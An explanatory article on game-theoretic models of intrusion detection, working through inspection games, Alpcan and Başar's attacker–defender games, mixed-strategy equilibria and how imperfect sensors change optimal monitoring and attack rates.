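# Intrusion-detection games: how attackers and detection systems are modelled against each other, and what the equilibria say about monitoring

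## What is an intrusion-detection game, and where did the idea come from?

An intrusion-detection game is a mathematical model of a contest between someone who attacks a computer network and the system that watches the network for attacks. It uses game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies situations where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Here, close monitoring is worthwhile only if attacks come, and an attacker benefits only when monitoring is lax. Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar, both then at the University of Illinois, gave the standard versions in a series of works that began in 2003. All of these works address the practical question of how much monitoring a defender should do.

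### Alarms and the two ways they go wrong

*Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) defines intrusion detection as monitoring events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of intrusion. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is the software or sensors that do this and raise an alarm when activity looks like an attack.

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems* (Hammar, 2021), a set of slides on a paper by Alpcan and Başar, describes a typical case in which an attacker reaches the network through a gateway. About thirty components sit behind the gateway, each with its own weaknesses. Each sensor looks for one weakness and reports either "alarm" or "no alarm" to the defender. Hammar then reduces the network to one component with one weakness and one sensor. That sensor raises an alarm with probability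 2/3 during an attack (the detection rate d) and 1/3 when there is no attack (the false-alarm rate f).

Suppose attacks come on one day in five. Over 300 days there are 60 attacks, of which the sensor flags 40 and misses 20. It also raises 80 false alarms on the 240 days without an attack. Two-thirds of the 120 alarms are therefore false, and 20 of the 180 days without an alarm have an attack. Somebody has to investigate the alarms. Alpcan and Başar point out in *Network Security* that experts are few, cannot oversee every system all the time, and think far more slowly than computers attack. In these games, "monitoring" mostly means allocating the experts' limited attention.

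### Why a fixed attack probability misleads

The obvious way to decide when to monitor is to estimate how often attacks happen and compare the time lost by watching with the time lost by not watching. Suppose a firm's logs show an attack on one day in fifty. A day of close watching that finds nothing wastes one hour of an analyst's time. An attack that nobody notices takes twenty hours to repair, and one that the analyst catches takes none. Watching every day then wastes an average of 0.98 hours a day, while never watching leads to an average of only 0.4 hours of repair a day, so the firm stops watching.

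But attackers may have stayed away because somebody was watching. Once they find out that nobody is, they attack daily and the firm loses twenty hours a day. The firm then revises its estimate and watches constantly, so the attackers leave and the analyst wastes an hour every day. The next estimate leads the firm to stop watching again. No single attack probability is right, because the probability changes with the policy the firm bases on it.

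Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared a firm that takes the attack probability as given (the decision-theory approach) with one that treats attackers as players in a game. Under most circumstances the second firm had lower costs, because the first often set its IDS too strict or too lax. Where the two methods led to nearly the same settings, decision theory did as well or better. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan also acknowledged that the game is harder to apply because it needs people's gains and losses as inputs, which are harder to estimate than an attack rate. Their sequel, *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004), extended the comparison to fraud detection in general. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) replied in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* that decision analysis can handle strategic opponents just as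 well in many settings. The two approaches are probably more similar than this disagreement suggests. An analyst can still use decision theory if the attack probability is modelled as responding to the firm's own policy, but working out that response is most of the work of solving a game.

### The basic ideas, from a ticket check

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on public transport in Munich as a small game with the same structure. The figures here are illustrative. A ride costs 3 euros, the fine for riding without a ticket is 60, and checking one passenger costs the transport company 6.

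The **players** are the company and a passenger. A **payoff** is what a player ends up with under a given combination of choices, and four combinations are possible:

| | Passenger pays | Passenger rides free |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | company −3, passenger −3 | company 54, passenger −60 |
| Company does not check | company 3, passenger −3 | company 0, passenger 0 |

A **best response** is the choice that gives a player the best result against a given choice by the opponent. If the company checks, the passenger's best response is to pay. If the passenger pays, the company's best response is not to check. The passenger's best response is then to ride free, which makes checking worthwhile again. The best responses run in a circle, as they did in the example of the firm with the logs.

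The way out is a **mixed strategy**, a rule that picks among actions at random with set probabilities. Let the company check one passenger in twenty. Riding free then costs 60/20 = 3 euros on average, exactly the fare, and the passenger has no reason to prefer either course. Let passengers ride free one time in ten. A check now earns the company 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 54 = 2.70 on average, and no check earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the company has no reason to change either. Such a pair of strategies, from which neither player gains by changing alone, is a **Nash equilibrium**. In symbols, if $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, $s_i^*$ that player's equilibrium strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ the opponent's, then

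$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every other strategy $s_i$ that player $i$ could use.

In equilibrium, each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs. How often the company checks depends on the fare and the fine, which are what a passenger stands to pay, and how often passengers cheat depends on the fine and the company's cost of checking. The simplest intrusion game has the same pattern.

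A game is **zero-sum** if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and **nonzero-sum** otherwise. The ticket game is nonzero-sum only because the price of a check goes to neither player. The two payoffs add up to 0 when the company does not check and to −6 when it does.

In a set of slides, Hammar reasonably asks whether mixed equilibria make sense in practice. For the defender they can, since a computer can choose at random which logs to read. The attacker's probability is easier to believe as a frequency across many attackers (or passengers) than as one person choosing at random.

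Munich's fare inspections provide a rough test of the theory. In this equilibrium the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, whatever the fare. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, the actual checking rate was close to the equilibrium rate, but he suspects that the checks were not random. Habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking, and the inspectors took too little account of how passenger numbers vary over the day. The first problem also applies to networks, where an attacker who can tell when close monitoring is running will wait until it stops.

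### From arms control to computers

An inspection game is a game between an inspector with limited resources and someone who may break a rule. Avenhaus dates the first serious attempts to analyse these games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms-control inspections. Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, modelled an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). These could be products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

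In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) restates Dresher's game and solves a more general one. The smallest case has two days, one inspection and at most one violation. The game is zero-sum, and the inspector gains 1 by catching a violation and loses 1 if it succeeds. If the inspector visits on day one, the other party can safely violate on day two. If the inspector waits, a violation on day two would be caught, but one on day one would succeed. In equilibrium, the inspector visits on day one with probability only 1/3, because an unused inspection still deters a violation on day two. The other party also violates on day one with probability 1/3, and the inspector loses 1/3 on average.

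Michael Maschler changed this picture in 1966 in two ways, both of which matter for computers. He dropped the zero-sum assumption, because a violation is bad for the inspector even when it is caught, since inspections are meant to prevent violations. He also let the inspector commit to a randomised schedule by announcing it first and keeping to it. Suppose that in the two-day game the inspector loses 1/2 from a caught violation instead of gaining 1. Without commitment, the other party now violates on day one with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If the inspector announces the same one-in-three schedule in advance, the other party does no better by violating on day one than by staying legal. It stays legal that day, and the inspector's average loss falls to 1/3. The other party might still violate because it is indifferent, but the inspector can make violating on day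 one strictly worse by announcing a probability slightly above one in three.

By 2002 there was enough work of this kind for a chapter in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). It covers arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance, and treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which someone must judge from imperfect evidence whether a violation took place. Any such test can make two errors, false alarms and misses. Avenhaus and Canty observe in *Inspector Leadership* that both parties want to avoid false alarms, which also undermines the zero-sum assumption.

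False alarms also have a less obvious effect, which Avenhaus derives in a game between a state and an arms-control inspectorate. If inspections never raise false alarms and cost nothing, the state complies when the chance of detection is high enough. Once false alarms are possible and costly, steady compliance cannot be an equilibrium, because an inspector who expected it would stop inspecting to avoid the cost of false alarms, and the state would then cheat. The state complies again if the inspector can credibly announce a false-alarm rate high enough to deter cheating.

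Most of this carried over to computers with little change. The IDS replaces the inspector, the attacker replaces the inspected party, and analysts' hours replace the limited number of visits. The two errors are the same. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, a paper on what an IDS is worth to a firm, cites Maschler's inspector games of 1966 and 1967. The opponent carries over less well. A state that has signed a treaty is known and usually complies, whereas a network attacker may be anonymous and may lose very little when the defender blocks an attempt. The attacker can also come back the next day, but Dresher's game ends when the inspector finds a violation.

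### Alpcan and Başar's contribution

Researchers brought game theory to intrusion detection in more than one way in 2003. That spring, Murali Kodialam and T. V. Lakshman published *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling*. In their game, a network operator inspects a sample of the packets (small units of data) on chosen links, within an overall limit, and an intruder picks the path where detection is least likely.

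Alpcan and Başar's *A Game Theoretic Approach to Decision and Analysis in Network Intrusion Detection* (December 2003) set out a general model of an IDS with a network of sensors. The model included a simple warning system for administrators and a nonzero-sum "security attack game" between attacker and IDS, parts of which they solved exactly. Their next conference paper, *A game theoretic analysis of intrusion detection in access control systems* (2004), which Hammar's slides present, added imperfect sensors. It analysed both a finite game, in which each player picks from a short list of actions, and a continuous-kernel game, in which each player chooses an amount.

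The 2006 paper *An intrusion detection game with limited observations* modelled a situation that changes over time. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010), in *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes*, describe its approach as a game with imperfect observations built on a finite-state Markov chain, a system that moves at random among a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The book *Network Security*, published online in December 2010, collected this work along with methods from optimisation, control theory and machine learning. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) takes its model of how weaknesses spread between machines partly from the book.

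### What the models leave out

Alpcan and Başar ask readers to take their book's models "merely as first steps" toward realistic ones. Manshaei and colleagues note that most security games have one attacker and one defender. The basic versions also assume that each player knows the other's payoffs. *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) relaxes the assumption about payoffs, and also allows for players who sometimes take an action they didn't intend or misread what the other did. Hammar adds that the finite game becomes hard to analyse for large systems, and that its equilibria depend heavily on payoff values that may be impossible to justify.

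The largest omission from the simplest game is probably time, because the game reduces an intrusion to a single choice, attack or not. In a real intrusion, the attacker scans for a weak machine, gets into it, moves on to others, and only then steals or destroys something. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) restores some of this sequence. Its attacker chooses when to start and stop an intrusion, and its defender sees only alerts and must decide when to act on them. But the model has just three states (no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over), so an attacker who has just got into one laptop is in the same state as one who is copying the customer database.

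## What does the simplest game say about how often to attack and to monitor?

The smallest game in Alpcan and Başar's book has one attacker, one defender and one network. The attacker either attacks or does nothing. The defender either monitors intensively or takes no major defensive action, which is the default response. This is a two-by-two bimatrix game, meaning that each player has two actions and a separate payoff table.

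Five numbers fill the tables. F is the defender's cost from a false alarm, M the loss from a missed attack and G the gain from a caught one. B is the attacker's benefit from an undetected attack and L the attacker's loss from being caught. Alpcan and Başar write all of these as costs, which the players try to keep low. With the signs reversed, so that higher is better, the defender's table is

| Defender's payoff | Attack | No attack |
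|---|---|---|
| Monitor | G | −F |
| Default | −M | 0 |

and the attacker's is

| Attacker's payoff | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | −L | 0 |
| Default | B | 0 |

This game has no false alarms, so F is what the defender loses by monitoring when there is no attack.

### Why neither side can settle on one action

Suppose all five numbers are positive, and start with no attack and the defender using the default response. The attacker then gains B by attacking. If the attacker attacks, the defender does better by monitoring closely, which turns a loss of M into a gain of G. Under monitoring, an attack loses the attacker L, so the attacker does better to stop. Once the attacks stop, the defender loses F by monitoring and returns to the default response.

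These steps pass through all four combinations of actions, and in each one a player wants to switch, so no pair of fixed actions is a Nash equilibrium. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, find the same kind of cycle in a game played on a network of routes. Their smallest example has two routes to two targets and a single perfect sensor. Wherever the defender puts the sensor, the attacker takes the other route, and the defender then wants to move the sensor there.

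### Solving for the two probabilities

Let p be the probability of an attack and q the probability of close monitoring. The players' average payoffs are

$$u_D = pqG - p(1-q)M - (1-p)qF = -pM + q\,[\,p(F+G+M) - F\,]$$

$$u_A = p\,[\,(1-q)B - qL\,] = p\,[\,B - q(B+L)\,]$$

The defender controls only q, so the sign of the first bracket decides what the defender should do. If it is positive, monitoring every day is best. If it is negative, never monitoring is best. Only when it is zero is the defender willing to mix the two. The second bracket does the same for the attacker, who controls only p. Setting both brackets to zero gives the only equilibrium:

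$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+G+M}, \qquad q^* = \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The first formula gives the break-even attack rate p*, above which monitoring is worthwhile. The firm with the logs has F = 1, M = 20 and G = 0, so its break-even rate is one day in 21. With one attack in fifty days, it was right to stop monitoring, but only as long as that rate held. It could not have learned B and L from the logs.

The ticket check on the Munich trains also fits this game. Relative to a paid ride that nobody checks, the company has F = 6, M = 3 and G = 51, and the passenger has B = 3 and L = 57. The formulas again show that passengers ride without paying one time in ten and the company checks one ride in twenty.

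If F = 10, M = 15, G = 5, B = 10 and L = 5, then p* = 10/30 = 1/3 and q* = 10/15 = 2/3. Over 90 days, the defender can expect to catch 20 attacks, miss 10, monitor on 40 days without an attack and not monitor on 20 more such days. It gains 100 from the caught attacks, loses 150 on the missed ones and loses 400 by monitoring on days without an attack. The last of these accounts for most of its losses, and the net loss is 450, or 5 a day. The attacker gains 100 from the missed attacks and loses 100 on the caught ones, so its average payoff is zero.

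### Why each probability contains only the opponent's payoffs

F, M and G do not appear in the formula for q*, and B and L do not appear in the formula for p*.

| Change from the base case | Attack probability p* | Monitoring probability q* | Defender's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| F falls from 10 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| M rises from 15 to 30 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
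| B rises from 10 to 20 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| L rises from 5 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Lowering the cost of monitoring doesn't make the defender monitor more often, and raising the penalty doesn't make the attacker attack less often, because each side's equilibrium rate is the one that leaves the other side indifferent. If the defender monitored less than two-thirds of the time, the attacker would attack every day, and the defender would then do better to monitor every day. If the defender monitored more than that, the attacker would never attack, and the defender would have no reason to monitor. In equilibrium the defender therefore monitors exactly two-thirds of the time, so that the attacker's expected gain from an attack is zero. That rate depends only on B and L.

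The defender's own payoffs affect the equilibrium attack rate, not the monitoring rate. When F is 5, the defender strictly prefers to monitor at an attack rate of one in three, so the equilibrium rate falls to one in five, where the defender is again willing to leave some days unwatched. Alpcan and Başar explain this by saying that a low false-alarm cost means extensive defence resources, which discourage attacks. That is a fair description as long as it isn't taken to mean that the defender monitors more often. Attackers hold back because the defender would respond if they attacked more often. Whether a defender should ignore its own costs when choosing q is disputed, and the answer changes if the defender can commit to a rate in advance.

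The formula for q* does agree with common sense that attackers with less to fear from being caught call for more monitoring. Alpcan and Başar contrast an attacker who is physically close to the network, and so has much to fear, with a script run from the other side of the globe. If L falls from 5 to 0.5, the equilibrium monitoring rate rises from 67% to 95%. At L = 0 it reaches 100%, because an attacker who loses nothing when caught expects to gain from attacking unless detection is certain.

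Alpcan and Başar note that multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the equilibrium unchanged. The defender's losses can therefore be measured in analyst hours and the attacker's in dollars. To calculate q*, the defender needs only the ratio of L to B.

### Is a caught attack really a gain?

With G = 5, the defender's best outcome is a day on which an attack comes and monitoring catches it, which is better than a day with no attack and no monitoring. At the equilibrium monitoring rate, the defender loses 1.67 on average on a day with an attack and 6.67 on a day without one, so this defender would like more attacks. A police unit that counts arrests or a researcher who collects malware samples might have such preferences, but the owner of a company network usually doesn't, because even a caught attack takes hours to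 investigate. For most networks a negative G seems more believable, although Lin and colleagues still follow the convention of giving the defender a positive payoff for every attack the sensors detect.

Much of the analysis still holds when G is negative, because the cycle of best responses depends on the defender preferring a caught attack to a missed one, which means G + M > 0. von Stengel's inspection game likewise allows a caught violation to be worse for the inspector than legal behaviour, as long as an uncaught one is worse still. If G fell below −M, monitoring would leave the defender worse off whether or not an attack occurred, so the defender would never monitor and the attacker would always attack.

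Changing only G in the base case, from 5 to −5, raises the attack probability from 1/3 to 1/2 and the defender's average cost from 5 to 7.5. The monitoring probability stays at 2/3. If M also rises from 15 to 25, G + M is again 20 and the attack probability returns to 1/3.

This is an instance of a general result that Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, take from earlier work. Adding to a player's payoffs an amount that depends only on the opponent's action doesn't change any best responses, so the equilibria stay the same. Here the added amount is a loss of 10 for every attack, caught or not. The frequencies of attack and monitoring are therefore the same for both defenders, but the first loses 5 a day and the second 8.33.

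### Playing safe instead

A cautious player may prefer a strategy that limits its losses whatever the opponent does, called the safe, min-max or maximin strategy. For fixed actions, Alpcan and Başar find that the attacker's safe action is not to attack, which guarantees a payoff of zero. The defender's safe action depends on whether F or M is larger. In the base case, the defender can lose at most 10 by monitoring and up to 15 with the default response, so its safe action is to monitor every day.

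The defender can do better by randomising. If the defender monitors with probability q, the average cost is 10q on a day without an attack and 15 − 20q on a day with one. Both equal 5 at q = 1/2. In general the safe rate is M/(F+G+M), as long as F + G is positive.

| Defender's average cost | No attacks | Attack one day in three | Attack every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never monitor | 0 | 5 | 15 |
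| Monitor half the days (safe) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitor two-thirds of days (equilibrium) | 6.67 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Monitor every day | 10 | 5 | −5 |

In the middle column, where attacks come one day in three, the defender loses 5 under every policy and so is indifferent between them. With the safe policy, the defender loses 5 in every column, so this policy, unlike the equilibrium policy, guarantees the equilibrium result.

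In some games, a player can guarantee their equilibrium payoff by playing a safe strategy instead of the equilibrium one. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a two-by-two game, discussed by John Harsanyi in 1964, in which the safe strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff of 1.5, while the equilibrium strategy yields only 0.4 if the opponent departs from equilibrium. Harsanyi thought the safe strategy was the rational choice in such games, and Robert Aumann found it hard to see why players would use the equilibrium. In laboratory experiments by Morgan and Sefton (2002), people sometimes chose one and sometimes the other. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, builds on his earlier finding that safe strategies can match the equilibrium payoff under fairly general conditions when the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability.

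Alpcan and Başar write in the opening chapter of their book that a defender who plays the equilibrium need not care whether the attacker is rational, because any deviation by the attacker lowers the defender's cost. In their third chapter they limit the claim to zero-sum games. The limit is needed, because in the table's base case an attacker who gives up raises the defender's cost from 5 to 6.67.

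Under the safe policy, the defender monitors half the time, so an attack earns 2.5 on average and the attacker attacks every day. The defender still loses only 5 a day, because each caught attack counts as a gain. If a caught attack is instead a loss (G = −5) and M is 25, the safe rate rises from 1/2 to 5/6. This is above the equilibrium rate of 2/3, so attacking is no longer worthwhile. The defender then loses 8.33 a day, all from monitoring when there is no attack. The safe policy has the practical advantage that the defender can calculate it without knowing B or L.

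### What the game takes for granted

Both players must know all five numbers, which Manshaei and colleagues would call complete information. Alpcan and Başar concede that players of security games often don't know each other's payoffs and must learn from estimates and observation. The requirement is hardest on the defender, because q* depends only on the attacker's payoffs. If the defender believes L is 5 when it is really 4, the defender monitors two-thirds of the time. Keeping the attacker at break-even would take 71%, so the attacker attacks every day.

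The players also choose simultaneously, in the sense that neither sees the other's choice before acting. If the attacker could check each morning whether close monitoring was on, they would attack whenever it was off, at a cost to the defender of 15. The defender would then monitor every day at a cost of 10, twice the equilibrium cost. Randomising therefore helps the defender only if the attacker can't see the day's draw, though the attacker may know the odds.

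In the simplest game, close monitoring always catches an attack, and the default response never does. If close monitoring instead catches only 80% of attacks, the defender has to monitor 83% of the time, because the average chance of catching an attack still has to reach two-thirds. If it catches less than two-thirds of attacks, even constant monitoring can't make attacking unprofitable.

The network is also a single target, so the defender never has to decide where to look.

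### What it means to monitor with probability 2/3

The most literal way to read the 2/3 is as a random audit, in which a program draws a number each morning and switches on close monitoring with probability 2/3. The draw has to be unpredictable. A rota of two days on and one day off has the same average, but an attacker who notices the pattern can attack on the third day. Lin and colleagues are careful to treat probabilities this way in their own game, where each draw selects one complete arrangement of sensors, not a fraction of a sensor.

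We can also read q as the share of traffic inspected, as in *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling*. If an intrusion consists of one packet, inspecting a random two-thirds of packets gives the attacker the same odds as the daily draw. Most intrusions are longer. If an intrusion takes eleven packets and inspecting any one of them would reveal it, inspecting a random one in ten catches it 69% of the time. The equilibrium sets how likely an attacker should be to get caught, and the amount of inspection this takes depends on what attacks look like.

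The probability p can also stand for the share of possible attackers who are active, since Alpcan and Başar's single "attacker" may represent many people. The formulas then assume that they all have the same B and L, which is unlikely. Suppose they differ, so that the monitoring rate needed to deter them is spread evenly between 50% and 80%. Raising q a little then deters a few attackers instead of all of them. In the base case, the defender is willing to mix when a third of them attack, which happens at q = 70%. If F falls from 10 to 5, the share has to drop to a fifth, which happens at q = 74%. When attackers differ in this way, cheaper monitoring does lead to more of it.

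## How does the game change when the defender sees alarms before acting?

In the simplest game, the defender decides whether to monitor without any evidence of what the attacker is doing. An IDS provides some evidence, so a defender who can wait for it has to choose a plan that covers what to do after an alarm and what to do when there is none.

In game theory, an information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing. A defender without a sensor has a single information set containing both "attack" and "no attack". A perfect sensor would split it into two, so the defender would always know whether there was an attack. Alpcan and Başar studied two cases in between, a reliable sensor that covers only half the network and a sensor that covers all of it but makes errors.

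### Two systems and one reliable sensor

In their 2003 paper, Alpcan and Başar modelled attacks as a game with dynamic information, in which the defender's knowledge depends on what the attacker has done. Their book works through a small case in which the defender protects two systems with one sensor. The sensor reliably reports attacks on system 2 but gives no reliable information about system 1. The attacker can attack neither system, either one, or both.

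If the sensor is silent, the attacker has attacked either nothing or system 1 alone. If it fires, the attacker has attacked either system 2 alone or both systems. These are the defender's two information sets, and in each the defender doesn't know whether system 1 is under attack. The defender can therefore plan for each set separately. In effect, the attacker first chooses whether to attack system 2, which the defender observes, and then secretly chooses whether to attack system 1.

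When the sensor is silent, the game and its solution are the same as in the single-system case. In the base case (F = 10, M = 15, G = 5, B = 10, L = 5), the attack probability is 1/3, the monitoring probability is 2/3 and the attacker's average payoff is zero.

When the sensor fires, the defender either defends system 2 alone or defends both systems. If the payoffs from the two systems simply add up, and a false alarm brings the attacker nothing, the table is

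| After the sensor fires | Attack on system 2 only | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| Defend system 2 only | defender G, attacker −L | defender G − M, attacker B − L |
| Defend both | defender G − F, attacker −L | defender 2G, attacker −2L |

Every entry includes a gain of G for the defender and a loss of L for the attacker, because the defender always catches the attack on system 2. Removing these constants leaves the table of the simplest game, so the equilibrium is the same. Once the sensor has fired, system 1 is also under attack with probability 1/3, and the defender covers it with probability 2/3.

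The attacker's average payoff, however, is −L, or −5, against zero when the sensor stays silent. The attacker therefore leaves system 2 alone, and in equilibrium the sensor never fires. The sensor still halves the defender's losses to 5 a day in total, because without it the defender would face the simplest game on both systems and lose 5 a day on each. Counting the attacks the sensor reports would miss this benefit.

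This result depends on what the defender would do if the sensor fired. If the defender then always covered system 2 and never system 1, attacking both would give the attacker B − L = 5, which is better than staying away. Covering system 1 at least a third of the time after an alarm is enough to deter this attack. The two-thirds in the equilibrium comes from solving the second information set as a game in its own right, even though play never reaches it.

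Alpcan and Başar's printed solution differs from this one in two places. They give the probability that the attacker targets only system 2 as (F+M)/(F+G+M), which is 5/6 in the base case, but their table for the defender leads to (G+M)/(F+G+M), or 2/3. At 5/6 the defender would strictly prefer to defend system 2 alone, so the pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium. The most likely explanation is a misprint that swapped F and G.

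The other difference is in the attacker's table, which counts the defender's false-alarm cost F as a gain for the attacker whenever the defender covers system 1 needlessly. With that entry, the defender covers both systems with probability B/(B+L+F) = 0.4, and the attacker's average payoff after setting off the sensor is still negative, at −1. If F were 20 instead of 10, that payoff would be about +0.7, and the attacker would hit system 2 every day, accepting certain detection there to waste the defender's effort on system 1.

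Such diversions do seem possible, but the tables are inconsistent about them, because a needless response gives the attacker nothing when the sensor is silent and F when it has fired. If the gain is F in both cases, the attacker's average payoff rises equally in both, and the attacker still loses L by touching system 2 and gains nothing extra. The attacker therefore avoids the watched system whether a needless response is worth F in both cases or nothing in both.

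### A sensor that makes mistakes

The 2004 paper drops the assumption that the sensor is reliable. The version Hammar presents has one system, with chance as a third player whose probabilities are fixed. The attacker first attacks or holds back. Chance then raises an alarm or not, at the rates already given for this sensor (d = 2/3 and f = 1/3). The defender sees only whether there is an alarm, then responds or carries on as normal. The defender therefore has two information sets, "alarm" and "no alarm", and each includes both the case where the attacker attacked and the case where the attacker held back.

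The payoffs are those of the base case, with two additions. The defender loses 10 by responding needlessly after a false alarm, but only 5 by doing so when there was no alarm. An attacker who has held back gains 5 when the defender responds to a false alarm.

The defender has four possible plans. Each entry in the table is the average payoff over the possible chance outcomes. For example, if the defender responds only to alarms and an attack comes, the alarm sounds two times in three and the defender gets 5; otherwise the defender misses the attack and gets −15. The average is 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 15 ≈ −1.67.

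| Defender's plan | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never respond | defender −15, attacker 10 | defender 0, attacker 0 |
| Respond to alarms only | defender −1.67, attacker 0 | defender −3.33, attacker 1.67 |
| Respond only when there is no alarm | defender −8.33, attacker 5 | defender −3.33, attacker 0 |
| Always respond | defender 5, attacker −5 | defender −6.67, attacker 1.67 |

Responding only when there is no alarm is never better than responding only to alarms. Which of the other plans is best depends on the attack probability p. Never responding is best when p is below 1/5, responding only to alarms is best when p is between 1/5 and 1/3, and responding every day is best when p is above 1/3.

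If the defender never responds, the attacker should attack every day, which pushes p above 1/5. If the defender responds to every alarm, or responds every day regardless of alarms, the attacker does better to hold back, which pushes p below 1/5. The only equilibrium is at p = 1/5, where the defender is willing to mix between ignoring alarms and responding to them.

Let r be the share of alarms the defender responds to. The attacker then gets 10 − 10r on average from attacking and 1.67r from holding back, because the defender sometimes responds to false alarms. These are equal at r = 6/7, or about 0.86. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks one day in five, and the defender responds to six alarms in seven and never responds without one.

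Bayes' rule turns the chance of an alarm given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alarm. With attacks on one day in five, it gives the same share of true alarms as the first example of this sensor:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f} = \frac{\tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac23}{\tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac45 \cdot \tfrac13} = \frac13$$

Two alarms in three are false. Responding to an alarm therefore gives the defender 1/3 × 5 − 2/3 × 10 = −5 on average, and ignoring it gives 1/3 × (−15) = −5. Since the two are equal, the defender can ignore one alarm in seven without losing anything. After a day without an alarm, the chance that there was an attack is 1/9. Responding would then lose 3.89 on average, against 1.67 for doing nothing, so the defender does not respond.

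The sensor lowers the attack probability from 1/3 to 1/5 and the defender's average cost from 5 a day to 3. Yet an attack is now less likely to meet a response than it was without the sensor (4/7 against 2/3). Because the attacker gains 5 from each needless response, holding back has become mildly profitable, so a smaller threat is enough to make attacking unattractive.

The single equilibrium in Hammar's slides depends on that payoff of 5, which assumes that the attacker gains when the defender responds to a false alarm. Without that payoff, holding back brings the attacker nothing, and attacking breaks even only if the defender responds to every alarm, because the detection rate of 2/3 happens to equal B/(B+L). Any attack probability between 1/5 and 1/3 is then an equilibrium. A slightly better sensor would give a single equilibrium even without that assumption.

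### How sensor quality sets the attack rate

The same reasoning works for any sensor. After an alarm, let the chance of an attack be η. A response gains G if there is an attack and loses F if there isn't, while ignoring the alarm loses M if there is an attack. The two are equal when ηG − (1 − η)F = −ηM, which means that

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{F}{G+M}$$

The left side is the odds of an attack given an alarm. Bayes' rule in odds form is that an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f:

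$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d}{f}$$

Putting the two together gives the attack rate that leaves the defender indifferent about responding:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{F}{G+M}\cdot\frac{f}{d}$$

In the 2004 game, the right side is 10/20 × 1/2 = 1/4, and odds of one to four are a probability of 1/5, as before. If an alarm is equally likely with or without an attack (d = f), the sensor is useless and the formula gives F/(F+G+M), the attack rate in the simplest game.

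The formula holds only if the threat of a response to alarms is enough to keep the attacker indifferent. If false alarms bring the attacker nothing, the chance of being caught has to be B/(B+L), as in the simplest game. A defender who responds to a share r of alarms, and never without one, catches a share rd of attacks, so

$$r = \frac{B}{d\,(B+L)}$$

This share can't exceed 1, so the detection rate d has to be at least B/(B+L). Above that value, the formula for p gives the equilibrium. Below it, responding to every alarm isn't enough to deter attacks, and the equilibrium takes a different form, in which a sensor can even encourage them. If a false alarm brings the attacker some gain H, the condition relaxes to d(B+L) + fH > B. In the 2004 game, the left side is 11.67 and the right side is 10, so the condition holds.

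If d rises from 2/3 to 0.8 in the base case, with no gain to the attacker from false alarms, the defender responds to 83% of alarms. At d = 0.95, the defender responds to 70%. A sensor that catches more attacks lets the defender ignore more of its alarms, because the overall chance of being caught deters the attacker, and that stays at two-thirds. The false-alarm rate does not affect r, only how often attacks come.

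The defender's average cost in equilibrium is pM, because the defender is indifferent between the equilibrium plan and never responding, which loses M on every attack and nothing else. This cost is 15/3 = 5 without a sensor and 15/5 = 3 with the one in the 2004 game. So in this equilibrium, the sensor saves the defender money only by reducing attacks.

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, had reached the same rule from a different model, in which a fixed minority of a firm's users are dishonest and may break in. The firm pays a cost each time it manually checks a user's records. A check finds an intrusion only with some probability, and finding it recovers only part of the damage. Their formula for the intrusion rate looks more complicated, but rearranging it gives the rule above, with F as the cost of a check and G + M as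 the expected recovery minus that cost.

In a made-up example, a check costs 1, an intrusion does 50 of damage, checks find 80% of intrusions, and the firm recovers half the damage when it finds one. A check on an intruder recovers 0.8 × 0.5 × 50 = 20 on average, so F = 1 and G + M = 20 − 1 = 19. Without an IDS, one user in 20 breaks in. With an IDS where d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the odds that a user breaks in are 1/19 × 1/9 = 1/171, or one user in 172.

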